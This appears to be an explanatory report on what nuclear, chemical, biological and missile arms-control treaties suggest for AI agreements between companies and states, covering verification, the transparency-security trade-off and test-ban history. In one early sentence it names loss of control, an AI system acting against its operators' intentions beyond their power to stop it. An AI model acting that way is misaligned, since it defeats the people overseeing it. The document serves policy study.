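# Arms-control-style agreements on AI between companies and states: what nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties suggest

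## What arms control agreements do and why they are rare

Arms control agreements limit the kind, number, testing or use of a dangerous technology between rivals, without necessarily abolishing it. The most widely accepted definition comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who in 1961 described arms control as military cooperation between "potential enemies" that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, only a few more than the number of wars between states. They cover warships, missiles, nuclear tests and poison gas, among other things. Governments and AI companies are now discussing whether similar agreements could reduce the worst risks of artificial intelligence while keeping useful AI available. The older treaties are the best available record of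 how such agreements turn out.

Arms control agreements take several forms. A ban forbids a weapon, as the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 do. A numerical limit lets each side keep the weapon but caps how many it may have; New START, between the United States and Russia, did this for long-range nuclear weapons. A limit on testing makes new weapons harder to develop but leaves existing ones alone. A limit on use applies only once fighting starts. States that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 promised not to use chemical or biological weapons against one another, but kept the right to make them and to retaliate with them. Under confidence-building measures, which restrict no weapons, the parties exchange information, announce exercises or keep a communication line open so that neither mistakes an accident for an attack. For AI and other new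 military technologies, Péczeli (2024) favours arms control that manages the competition without restricting development.

Whatever form an agreement takes, each side needs to know whether the other is complying. Monitoring means gathering evidence of compliance or violations, and verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement. A state can monitor without anyone's permission by using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, known as national technical means. It can also monitor with the other side's cooperation, through inspectors, instruments inside a factory or written declarations.

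On the AI side, the parties would include frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A developer makes a model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months to fit the model to a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the run uses. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that using a finished model takes far less computing than training it, and that a finished model can leak or be stolen, so the training run is the better point to control. An agreement might address misuse, where somebody uses a model to break into computer systems or make a biological weapon; loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop it; and military accidents. As an example of an accident, Wan,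 Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe a school in Minab, Iran, which an American missile destroyed on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. They cite a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was an AI-driven targeting system using old data that still listed the school as a military compound.

### The incentive problem

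In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, roughly 2.2% of global GDP. Much of that spending cancels out. If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, they may end up about as secure as if neither had built any, but poorer. Yet rivals seldom agree to stop. The usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

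To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose two rivals can each hold back or race. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A side that cheats on a deal without being detected gets 4. If the other side catches it, the deal collapses, the race resumes and the cheat gets 2.

Let *p* be the chance that cheating is detected. A party that cheats gets 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p* on average, while an honest party gets 3. Cheating is therefore worse than honesty on average when *p* exceeds 1/2, so even imperfect monitoring can deter it.

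Suppose inspection also exposes secrets worth 1.5*p* to each side, so closer inspection reveals more. Inspectors visit honest parties and cheats alike, so deterring cheating still requires *p* to be above 1/2. But the deal is now worth only 3 − 1.5*p*, which is more than the 2 from racing only if *p* is below 2/3. A deal can therefore work only when *p* is between 1/2 and 2/3. If the secrets are worth 2.5*p*, the deal beats racing only if *p* is below 2/5, which is too low to deter cheating. No level of inspection then works, even though both sides would still rather hold back than race.

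### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, because enough access to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival could exploit. In their model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond with costly measures such as war, sanctions or arming in turn. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A gives it better terms in whatever they are disputing. B can either open itself to monitoring or stay closed, leaving A to rely on its own intelligence.

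A deal with B closed can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

*S* is what the two sides together save by having a deal, and therefore the most A can offer B for compliance. λ is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon, τ is the chance that A detects work that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the cost of the work. *G* is B's gain from having the weapon, compared with getting caught. δ discounts the future. The left side is what B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. A's monitoring has to be better if B can arm faster or if the weapon would change the balance more. In the invented example, raising the reward for undetected cheating from 4 to 6 raises the required detection rate from 1/2 to 3/4. When the loss from exposed secrets is 1.5*p*, that change alone is enough to prevent a deal.

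If A's own intelligence falls short, B can open up and raise τ. This adds a second condition. In the simple example, lost secrets were just a drawback. In the model, once A has seen inside, it may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the bargain, and B, foreseeing this, refuses to open up. A deal is therefore possible only if the minimum openness that reassures A is below the maximum that is safe for B. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

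In the model, if transparency revealed nothing of military use, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. Monitoring could then be good enough for one side to learn of any cheating at once, leaving it no worse off than if it had never signed. Breakout, meaning a quick move from apparent compliance to a prohibited capability, would be no reason to refuse. This result depends on the assumption that both sides gain by avoiding the race. A state that expects to win the race outright, and to keep what it wins, may see no gain in avoiding it.

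The trade-off is harsher for some activities and parties than for others. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check them without searching military bases. Turning the finished material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that could be done at many bases and mistaken for ordinary explosives testing, so verifying a ban on it with the same confidence requires much more intrusive inspection. The trade-off is also harsher when the inspected building holds other secrets. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has less to lose from an inspection than one where the army runs the plant.

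### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. In one, the United States wanted proof after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it planned to resume once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, most of all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow the government. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime. The United States mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

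The recordings are unusually direct evidence of why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman also argue that without the trade-off there would have been a deal and no war in 2003. That is harder to accept, because a government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for clean inspections.

Between the world wars the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one, so the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930) had no inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. The powers knew inspections could work, since inspectors had checked German disarmament after 1919. But Britain did not want inspectors at home. Its stocks of war material had run low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty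 worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which was relying on a British guarantee against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers could instead have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, since they wouldn't have had to tell a lorry from a troop carrier, but it would have harmed every economy. Any proposal to make an AI limit easier to check by widening it involves the same trade-off.

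The superpowers' record broadly fits the theory. The CIA observed in a 1951 report that thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder and American disclosures more likely. Most later agreements covered only what each side could watch for itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles included inspections, but only after both governments had dropped the idea of letting inspectors go anywhere at any time and decided that a narrower scheme was safe enough.

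The three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. So the trade-off arose where the stakes were high, though we can't tell from this figure how many failed agreements the trade-off explains. Coe and Vaynman also suggest what might ease it. States could use a neutral inspector who reports only a yes or a no, although the CIA's penetration of the United Nations teams in Iraq shows how that can go wrong. Relatively open societies should find it easier to deal with one another. Better sensors can also replace inspectors. In the invented example, suppose satellites give a detection rate of 0.4 without revealing any secrets, and only detection above that level reveals them, at the steep rate of 2.5. A deal then works at any detection rate between 1/2 and 4/5, whereas no deal was possible before.

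### Missile silos and fermenters

The technology being limited matters as much as the sensor used to monitor it. Almost all technology is dual use, with both civilian and military (or useful and harmful) applications, so that label alone does not separate the easy cases from the hopeless ones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) splits dual use into two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the prohibited use of a technology from the permitted one. Integration is how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in other military activity. Inspectors have to look harder when the uses are difficult to distinguish, and they see more that they were not meant to see when the technology is deeply integrated.

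Missiles in silos are a favourable case for arms control because silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian purpose. Long-range missiles were harder to separate from space programmes in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union launched satellites and tested missiles with the same boosters from the same facilities. American intelligence analysts noted in a 1962 estimate how closely the two programmes were linked. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked to inspect space-launch sites too, and the Soviet Union refused. By the end of the decade, missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. In the 1970s, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed limits in the SALT talks.

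Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for that change. Vaynman and Volpe credit the silos, citing a 1971 intelligence estimate that attributed the new clarity to visible differences between the rockets. Both probably mattered, since analysts can only tell things apart in satellite images if they look different. The silo explanation is more useful for designing an agreement, because the parties can sometimes change how they build or deploy something so that others can recognise it.

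*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a fermenter as the opposite case, because the same vessel may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. An observer learns almost nothing from outside the plant, but an inspector who goes inside may learn a company's most valuable process.

Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapon technologies by these two properties. Some changed over time, which gives 29 cases.

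| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, early satellites. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Agreements rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements are narrow or need intrusive inspections. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

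They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only treaty there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Later talks on adding inspections failed.

The sorting is less mechanical than the table suggests. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate modern chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same. Both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet Vaynman and Volpe place the technologies in different cells because, after looking at how the negotiations went, they judged that industry's objections were manageable for chemicals and decisive for biotechnology. That may well be right as history, but the two properties alone would not have predicted which treaty got inspectors.

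They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They argue that military and civilian systems will look alike and that any inspection deep enough to tell them apart would expose too much other information, so states may do better to regulate conduct than possession. Their data do not test this directly. The appendix scores semiconductors and high-performance computers as dead-zone technologies, but the 24 technologies exclude both because they are not weapons in themselves and states had never seriously considered limiting them. Daley puts large-scale AI training somewhere between the silo and the fermenter. A cluster of thousands of advanced chips is a physical installation that draws a lot of power and depends on a concentrated supply chain, all of which outsiders can hope to observe. It is much harder to see what the cluster is working on, and the same machines may serve a commercial product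 one week and an intelligence agency the next. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend heavily on whether it limits what AI does or the large training runs that produce it.

### When governments want a limit and can keep one

Arms control faces other obstacles besides information. Lamberth and Scharre, surveying a longer list of weapons, divide the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. In judging desirability, governments weigh how useful a weapon is against how horrible it seems, which Lamberth and Scharre define as causing needless suffering, killing indiscriminately or destabilising relations between states. Nuclear weapons are far more terrible than chemical ones, but most states have renounced chemical weapons instead, because nuclear weapons are uniquely useful to the governments that own them. On this view, arms control mostly succeeds with weapons that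 are not especially valuable. This suggests that AI will be hard to limit, since many militaries regard it as decisive.

The feasibility of an arms control agreement depends on whether its rule is clear, whether states can obey it, whether they can check on each other, and how few countries it needs. Complete bans are clearer than rules allowing some uses, and they have generally held up better in war. Obeying a rule can be hard because states may break it by accident. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint that both sides had shown towards cities ended. Legal form seems to matter less. Governments have broken binding treaties, and they have kept informal understandings, usually because they feared that the other side would retaliate in kind.

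New technology also makes agreements harder to write, because the drafters have to guess how it will develop. Before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas released from projectiles, but in 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The drafters of a 1907 rule against bombing "undefended" cities did not foresee that no city could do much to defend itself against bombers. But a ban can be easier to get before armies rely on a weapon. States banned blinding lasers early, defining them by their purpose instead of their power, and that ban has held.

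Software makes checking harder still, since a state could update the program after passing an inspection. Lamberth and Scharre suggest, among other options, limiting something visible instead. For example, states worried about swarms of small, smart armed drones could ban all small armed drones. This is similar to the motor-vehicle solution, but states would give up much less.

Even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators, but Lamberth and Scharre argue that partly successful agreements can still improve stability and spare civilians. A partly successful agreement is one that reduces harm even though some parties cheat, leave or never join.

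### What a count of treaties can tell

Wan and colleagues at Uppsala University sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body with rights of access confirms what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure. The lowest level has no oversight and contains nearly 40% of the agreements, more than any other level.

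States concluded 17 new agreements with the strongest kind of verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The categories are rough. The verified agreements Wan and colleagues name include the SALT talks, where each superpower relied on its own satellites, and the missile treaties under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites. Neither involved an independent body. The 40% is also a share of agreements, so a minor treaty counts as much as one covering two nuclear arsenals. Vaynman's wider definition yields 225 agreements, compared with Uppsala's 128, and using it might change the percentages. A signature also does not always bind a state. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 announced it would leave, according to the Alva Myrdal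 Centre (2026), which keeps the Uppsala database.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, using weights they chose themselves. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than the rest. But the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82, against 58.69 for START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The researchers concluded that politics at the time of negotiation explained such gaps better than the danger of the weapon did.

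Researchers disagree about which political conditions make these agreements possible. Wan, Tefera and colleagues think strong verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this moment passed after the 1990s. Vaynman takes almost the opposite view of trust, arguing that a state signs nothing when it is sure its rival will cheat. When upheaval in the rival's domestic politics makes the state less sure, it takes a chance on an agreement, with intrusive inspections as insurance. Both explanations predict a cluster of treaties around the end of the Cold War, so counting treaties by decade cannot decide between them.

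Counting a treaty's provisions does not show how states behaved. The Washington naval treaty had no inspectors, yet it held down battleship building for more than a decade. Comparing how states behaved under strong and weak oversight would not show what the treaties achieved either, because governments choose the level of oversight. They skip inspections where cheating is easy to spot or the weapon seems hardly worth having, and insist on them where they expect trouble. A treaty without oversight may therefore have a clean record because of the kind of weapon it covers. To know what any treaty achieved, we would need to know what its members would have built without it.

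People also disagree about what an agreement is for. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) separates three aims: disarmament, stability between armed rivals, and advantage over an opponent. The interwar naval treaties failed to prevent war, but they saved money on battleships for a time. They also served American and British planners who wanted an advantage, because they held Japan to six-tenths of the naval strength that each country allowed itself.

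## Nuclear test bans: limits drawn where cheating could be detected

Nuclear test bans restrict the explosions that designers use to try out new weapons. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, and a 1974 treaty capped the size of underground tests. A 1996 treaty bans every nuclear explosion but has never come into force. The 1963 limit closely followed what each side could detect from outside the other's territory, while the 1974 limit had more to do with what weapons designers wanted.

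### Three inspections or seven

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Fallout from the American Bravo test of 1954 reached a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to a crew member's death. Public alarm grew, and in the summer of 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to monitor a test ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. The three governments stopped testing that autumn and began negotiating a comprehensive ban. The pause lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

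Seismometers could detect most underground tests but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. American officials once discussed 100 visits a year, but by the early 1960s their usual figure was 20, based on sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three in 1960 and withdrew the offer in 1961. The Soviet Union returned to two or three in December 1962, but by then the two sides disagreed even about what they had already offered. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had mentioned two to four visits, and Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number mentioned was eight to ten. The United States came down to seven in February 1963, and Kennedy was willing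 to consider six or even five, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

If 20 visits would have sampled a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. For a rough estimate, suppose ten of those were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random, and a visit always showed whether a tremor was a test. Three visits would then have had about a 27% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have had about a 53% chance. The difference between the two governments' numbers therefore mattered, but neither number followed from the seismology. Real inspectors would also have done better than chance, because they would have used intelligence to choose the most likely sites.

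Estimates of how many earthquakes could be mistaken for explosions were also unreliable. In January 1959 American officials announced that far more earthquakes resembled explosions than the Geneva experts had thought. The Air Force had overestimated how often small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union, and its work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. With the correct, lower count, each inspection would have covered a larger share of the suspicious events.

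Khrushchev objected to the inspectors themselves. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", which is an example of the transparency-security trade-off. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site. The two leaders also discussed unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. Khrushchev suggested three locations, but Kennedy answered that they lay outside the main earthquake zones and so would do little to identify earthquakes.

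Negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 12 days in July 1963, after leaving out underground tests. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The parties could monitor all three environments with their own national technical means, so none of them had to admit inspectors.

### What the partial ban stopped and what it moved

The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China never signed the treaty. France held 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s, and China held 23 between 1964 and 1980. In 16 years, the two countries together set off less than a third as many atmospheric explosions as the other three powers had in six. A 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in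 the United States. Nobody knows how many deaths the treaty prevented, but it ended the largest source of fallout even though two nuclear powers did not join.

Testing continued underground. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts about 220 underground explosions by the United States and about 278 by the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1990. Together that is about 36 a year, compared with about 38 a year in the atmosphere in 1953–58, a figure that includes British tests. The periods are not strictly comparable, but the pace of testing clearly did not collapse. Underground tests cost more, but designers still used them to develop new warheads. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had accepted the treaty only on condition that testing continued and monitoring improved.

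The treaty did little to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which was Kennedy's other aim. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China. China tested its first bomb 14 months after the treaty was signed. A comprehensive ban might not have stopped China either, since American intelligence officials doubted that the Soviet Union could dissuade it.

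### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions and produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. To tell explosions from earthquakes, seismologists compare the two kinds of wave and look at the event's depth and location. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, reported that depth or location alone ruled out an explosion for over 90% of Soviet tremors. It concluded that a network outside the Soviet Union could identify explosions of about one kiloton if nobody tried to hide them.

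The harder dispute was about whether a country could hide its tests. From 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that a country could muffle a test by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique known as decoupling. The pressure spreads over the cavity's walls, and if the cavity is big enough, the rock flexes without breaking. The seismic signal can then be 70 times smaller at low frequencies, though only about 7 to 10 times smaller at high ones.

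Muffling a nuclear test by setting it off in an underground cavity works only for small explosions. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity large and strong enough to muffle an explosion above 10 kilotons. Below that size, a country determined to cheat could probably do it in a salt deposit. Below one or two kilotons, even a dense seismic network inside the Soviet Union might detect a muffled test without being able to distinguish it from a small earthquake or a mining blast. Experts' estimates of the smallest test that a good network could reliably monitor ranged from 1 to 10 kilotons. They disagreed partly about the science and partly about which safeguards the Soviet Union would accept.

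Better analysis countered another way of hiding a test, which was to fire it during an earthquake. A Norwegian station recorded a Soviet explosion of about half a kiloton roughly a minute after a large earthquake. The explosion can't be seen in the ordinary recording, but it shows clearly once analysts filter out the low frequencies.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon's arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, then raised the figure to 150 because the Secretary of Defense insisted. Foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored compliance with any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the Americans most likely chose 150 because it interfered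 least with their own programme. The limit did not take effect until 1976, which left nearly two years for testing larger designs.

Nobody can weigh an explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists measure the waves it sends out and convert their size into an estimate of the yield, the energy released:

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

*M* is the seismic magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield, and the bias correction accounts for the rock under each test site. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly, so the same bomb looks bigger there. American scientists had seen the problem in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. Training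 compute and pretraining loss (how badly an AI model predicts text after its first stage of training) would also be indirect measures, and converting them into an estimate of the model's capability could introduce errors too.

The measurements had random error as well as bias. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The negotiators had also agreed to what officials called the "whoops" clause, which let each side slightly exceed the limit by accident once or twice a year.

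When the limit took effect, the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The evidence for those accusations was weak. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and the same methods put about as many American tests above it. These figures come from an Office of Technology Assessment study that van der Vink directed, so his later article with Paine does not independently confirm them. But statisticians at Livermore, where Teller had argued against test bans, also found the Soviet pattern consistent with compliance.

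Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. A government planning to cheat could not have relied on such an error. A 300-kiloton test had only a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more. If the random errors were independent, the chance that two such tests would both look legal was 1 in 1,600. Repeated cheating would therefore tend to be detected, unless a bias shifted every measurement in the same direction.

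Combining different kinds of seismic wave reduces the random error. With *Z* independent methods, each uncertain by a factor of *K*, the combined uncertainty factor is

*F* = *K*^(1/√*Z*)

Combining two methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. To remove the bias, however, the Americans needed data from explosions of known yield at the Soviet site. The treaty provided for an exchange of such data, but only once it was ratified. Senators were holding up ratification partly because they doubted the yield estimates, so the United States went without the data that could have improved them.

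### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted a different method, CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But the method needs the host's cooperation for every test, so it cannot detect secret tests.

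In 1988 the two governments tested both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists watched an American test in Nevada, where CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the legal limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations measured 140, which the Soviet press said was the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was legal, and they were probably right, since an uncertainty factor of 1.3 is more than enough to explain the difference. But CORRTEX, the method they preferred, had produced the same kind of apparent violation that they had cited against the Soviet Union.

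The experiment and the related exchange of test data gave both sides known yields to compare with their seismic estimates. The governments then agreed on detailed rules for on-site measurement, and in September 1990 the Senate approved the treaty unanimously. In *Verification of the Threshold Test Ban*, Panofsky judged the new rules adequate but expensive, because checking a test could cost a significant fraction of what the test cost. By then the limit mattered less, because missiles had become more accurate and designers could extrapolate from smaller explosions.

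### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Both superpowers also saw civilian uses for nuclear explosions, and a weapon test could easily be disguised as a civilian one. The United States explored these uses from 1957 and carried out its last civilian explosion in 1973. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100, for purposes such as digging canals, creating underground gas storage and fracturing rock to release oil.

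The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 allowed civilian nuclear explosions but limited each one to 150 kilotons, the same cap that applied to weapons tests, and limited groups fired together to a total of 1,500 kilotons. The United States and the Soviet Union, its two signatories, could therefore no longer exceed the cap on weapons tests by calling a test peaceful. Critics complained that the treaty also made such explosions respectable for other countries, two years after India had described its first nuclear explosion as peaceful.

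The 1996 treaty went further, banning "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapon tests (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). States had little left to give up by then, because environmental opposition had effectively halted the Soviet programme in 1988 and planners of one Soviet dam had replaced nuclear explosives with chemical ones.

### Twenty years of preparation

Scientists began designing the monitoring for a complete ban long before governments were ready to negotiate one. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists from both sides of the Cold War. Its members specified what an international seismic network would need, but had no power to negotiate a treaty. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) says governments agreed to pay for stations and trials because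 the group was formally linked to the conference. Ola Dahlman, one of the group's chairmen, concluded that such work can start without a commitment to negotiate. The group's work lasted 20 years, though, and Daley argues that an equivalent for AI would need much shorter cycles of joint testing.

Private scientists also helped. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakhstan test site. One instrument detected a chemical explosion of only ten tons from 255 kilometres away.

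Negotiators in Geneva failed to reach consensus on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in August 1996, so its supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the treaty's monitoring network of about 300 stations, which record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network already operates provisionally.

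The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of the Arms Control Association, which supports the treaty, reports 188 signatures and no state openly violating it. India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested since 1996, never signed. The treaty also doesn't fully explain the wider pause in testing, since the Soviet Union held its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992.

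### Who decides what is adequate

Gallagher's book *The Politics of Verification* follows American test-ban debates from Eisenhower to Clinton. It argues that "adequate" verification is a political judgment. Instruments and the difficulty of evasion limit which judgments are plausible, and politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty strongly supports this argument. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty in yield estimates because a series of large illegal tests would be detected and a single missed test would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration considered the same uncertainty unacceptable, although seismologists could by then measure yields more accurately. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, a Livermore paper, called a verifiable complete ban "a contradiction in terms" because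 no technology can rule out every tiny explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted the same physical limit but concluded that a complete ban could still be adequately verifiable if its benefits outweighed the harm from undetected tests.

Some officials also used doubts about verification to delay a ban they opposed for other reasons. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that government opponents of a ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because working on it took time away from pursuing a complete ban. In 1987 the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

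Still, politics could not make a muffled one-kiloton explosion detectable, and in 1963 the negotiators reached a treaty by leaving out the tests they could not agree how to check. Better measurement may also have helped end the accusations in 1990, but the Cold War was ending at the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

A current dispute involves explosions at the bottom of the detectable range. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very low-yield test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The Arms Control Association says data from the international network and other civilian seismometers are inconclusive. If the treaty had been in force, a party could have requested a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. President Trump has instead threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

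## Missile treaties from INF to New START: inspection between rivals

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with their arms agreements from outside each other's territory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, was their first with intrusive inspections. By the summer of 1988, each side had inspectors at the other's missile bases and a team stationed outside one of its missile factories. START (1991) and New START (2010) extended inspection to long-range nuclear weapons, but all three treaties have now ended.

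### What the INF Treaty banned

The INF Treaty banned only ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional, according to the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft stayed legal. Popular accounts often get this wrong. The Moscow Times (2012), for instance, described the ban as covering all nuclear missiles in that range. The treaty also didn't limit warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that both sides could reuse them on other weapons.

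The INF Treaty lists the banned missiles by name. International Information Programs, a former US government information office, counted how many of each type the two sides eliminated.

| Missile | Country | Range class | Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pershing II | United States | Intermediate | 234 |
| BGM-109G cruise missile | United States | Intermediate | 443 |
| Pershing IA | United States | Shorter | 169 |
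| SS-20 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 654 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 149 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | Intermediate | 6 |
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 718 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | Shorter | 239 |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | Soviet Union | Tested, never deployed | 80 |

The INF Treaty covered "shorter-range" missiles, which could travel 500 to 1,000 kilometres, and "intermediate-range" missiles, which could travel more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692.

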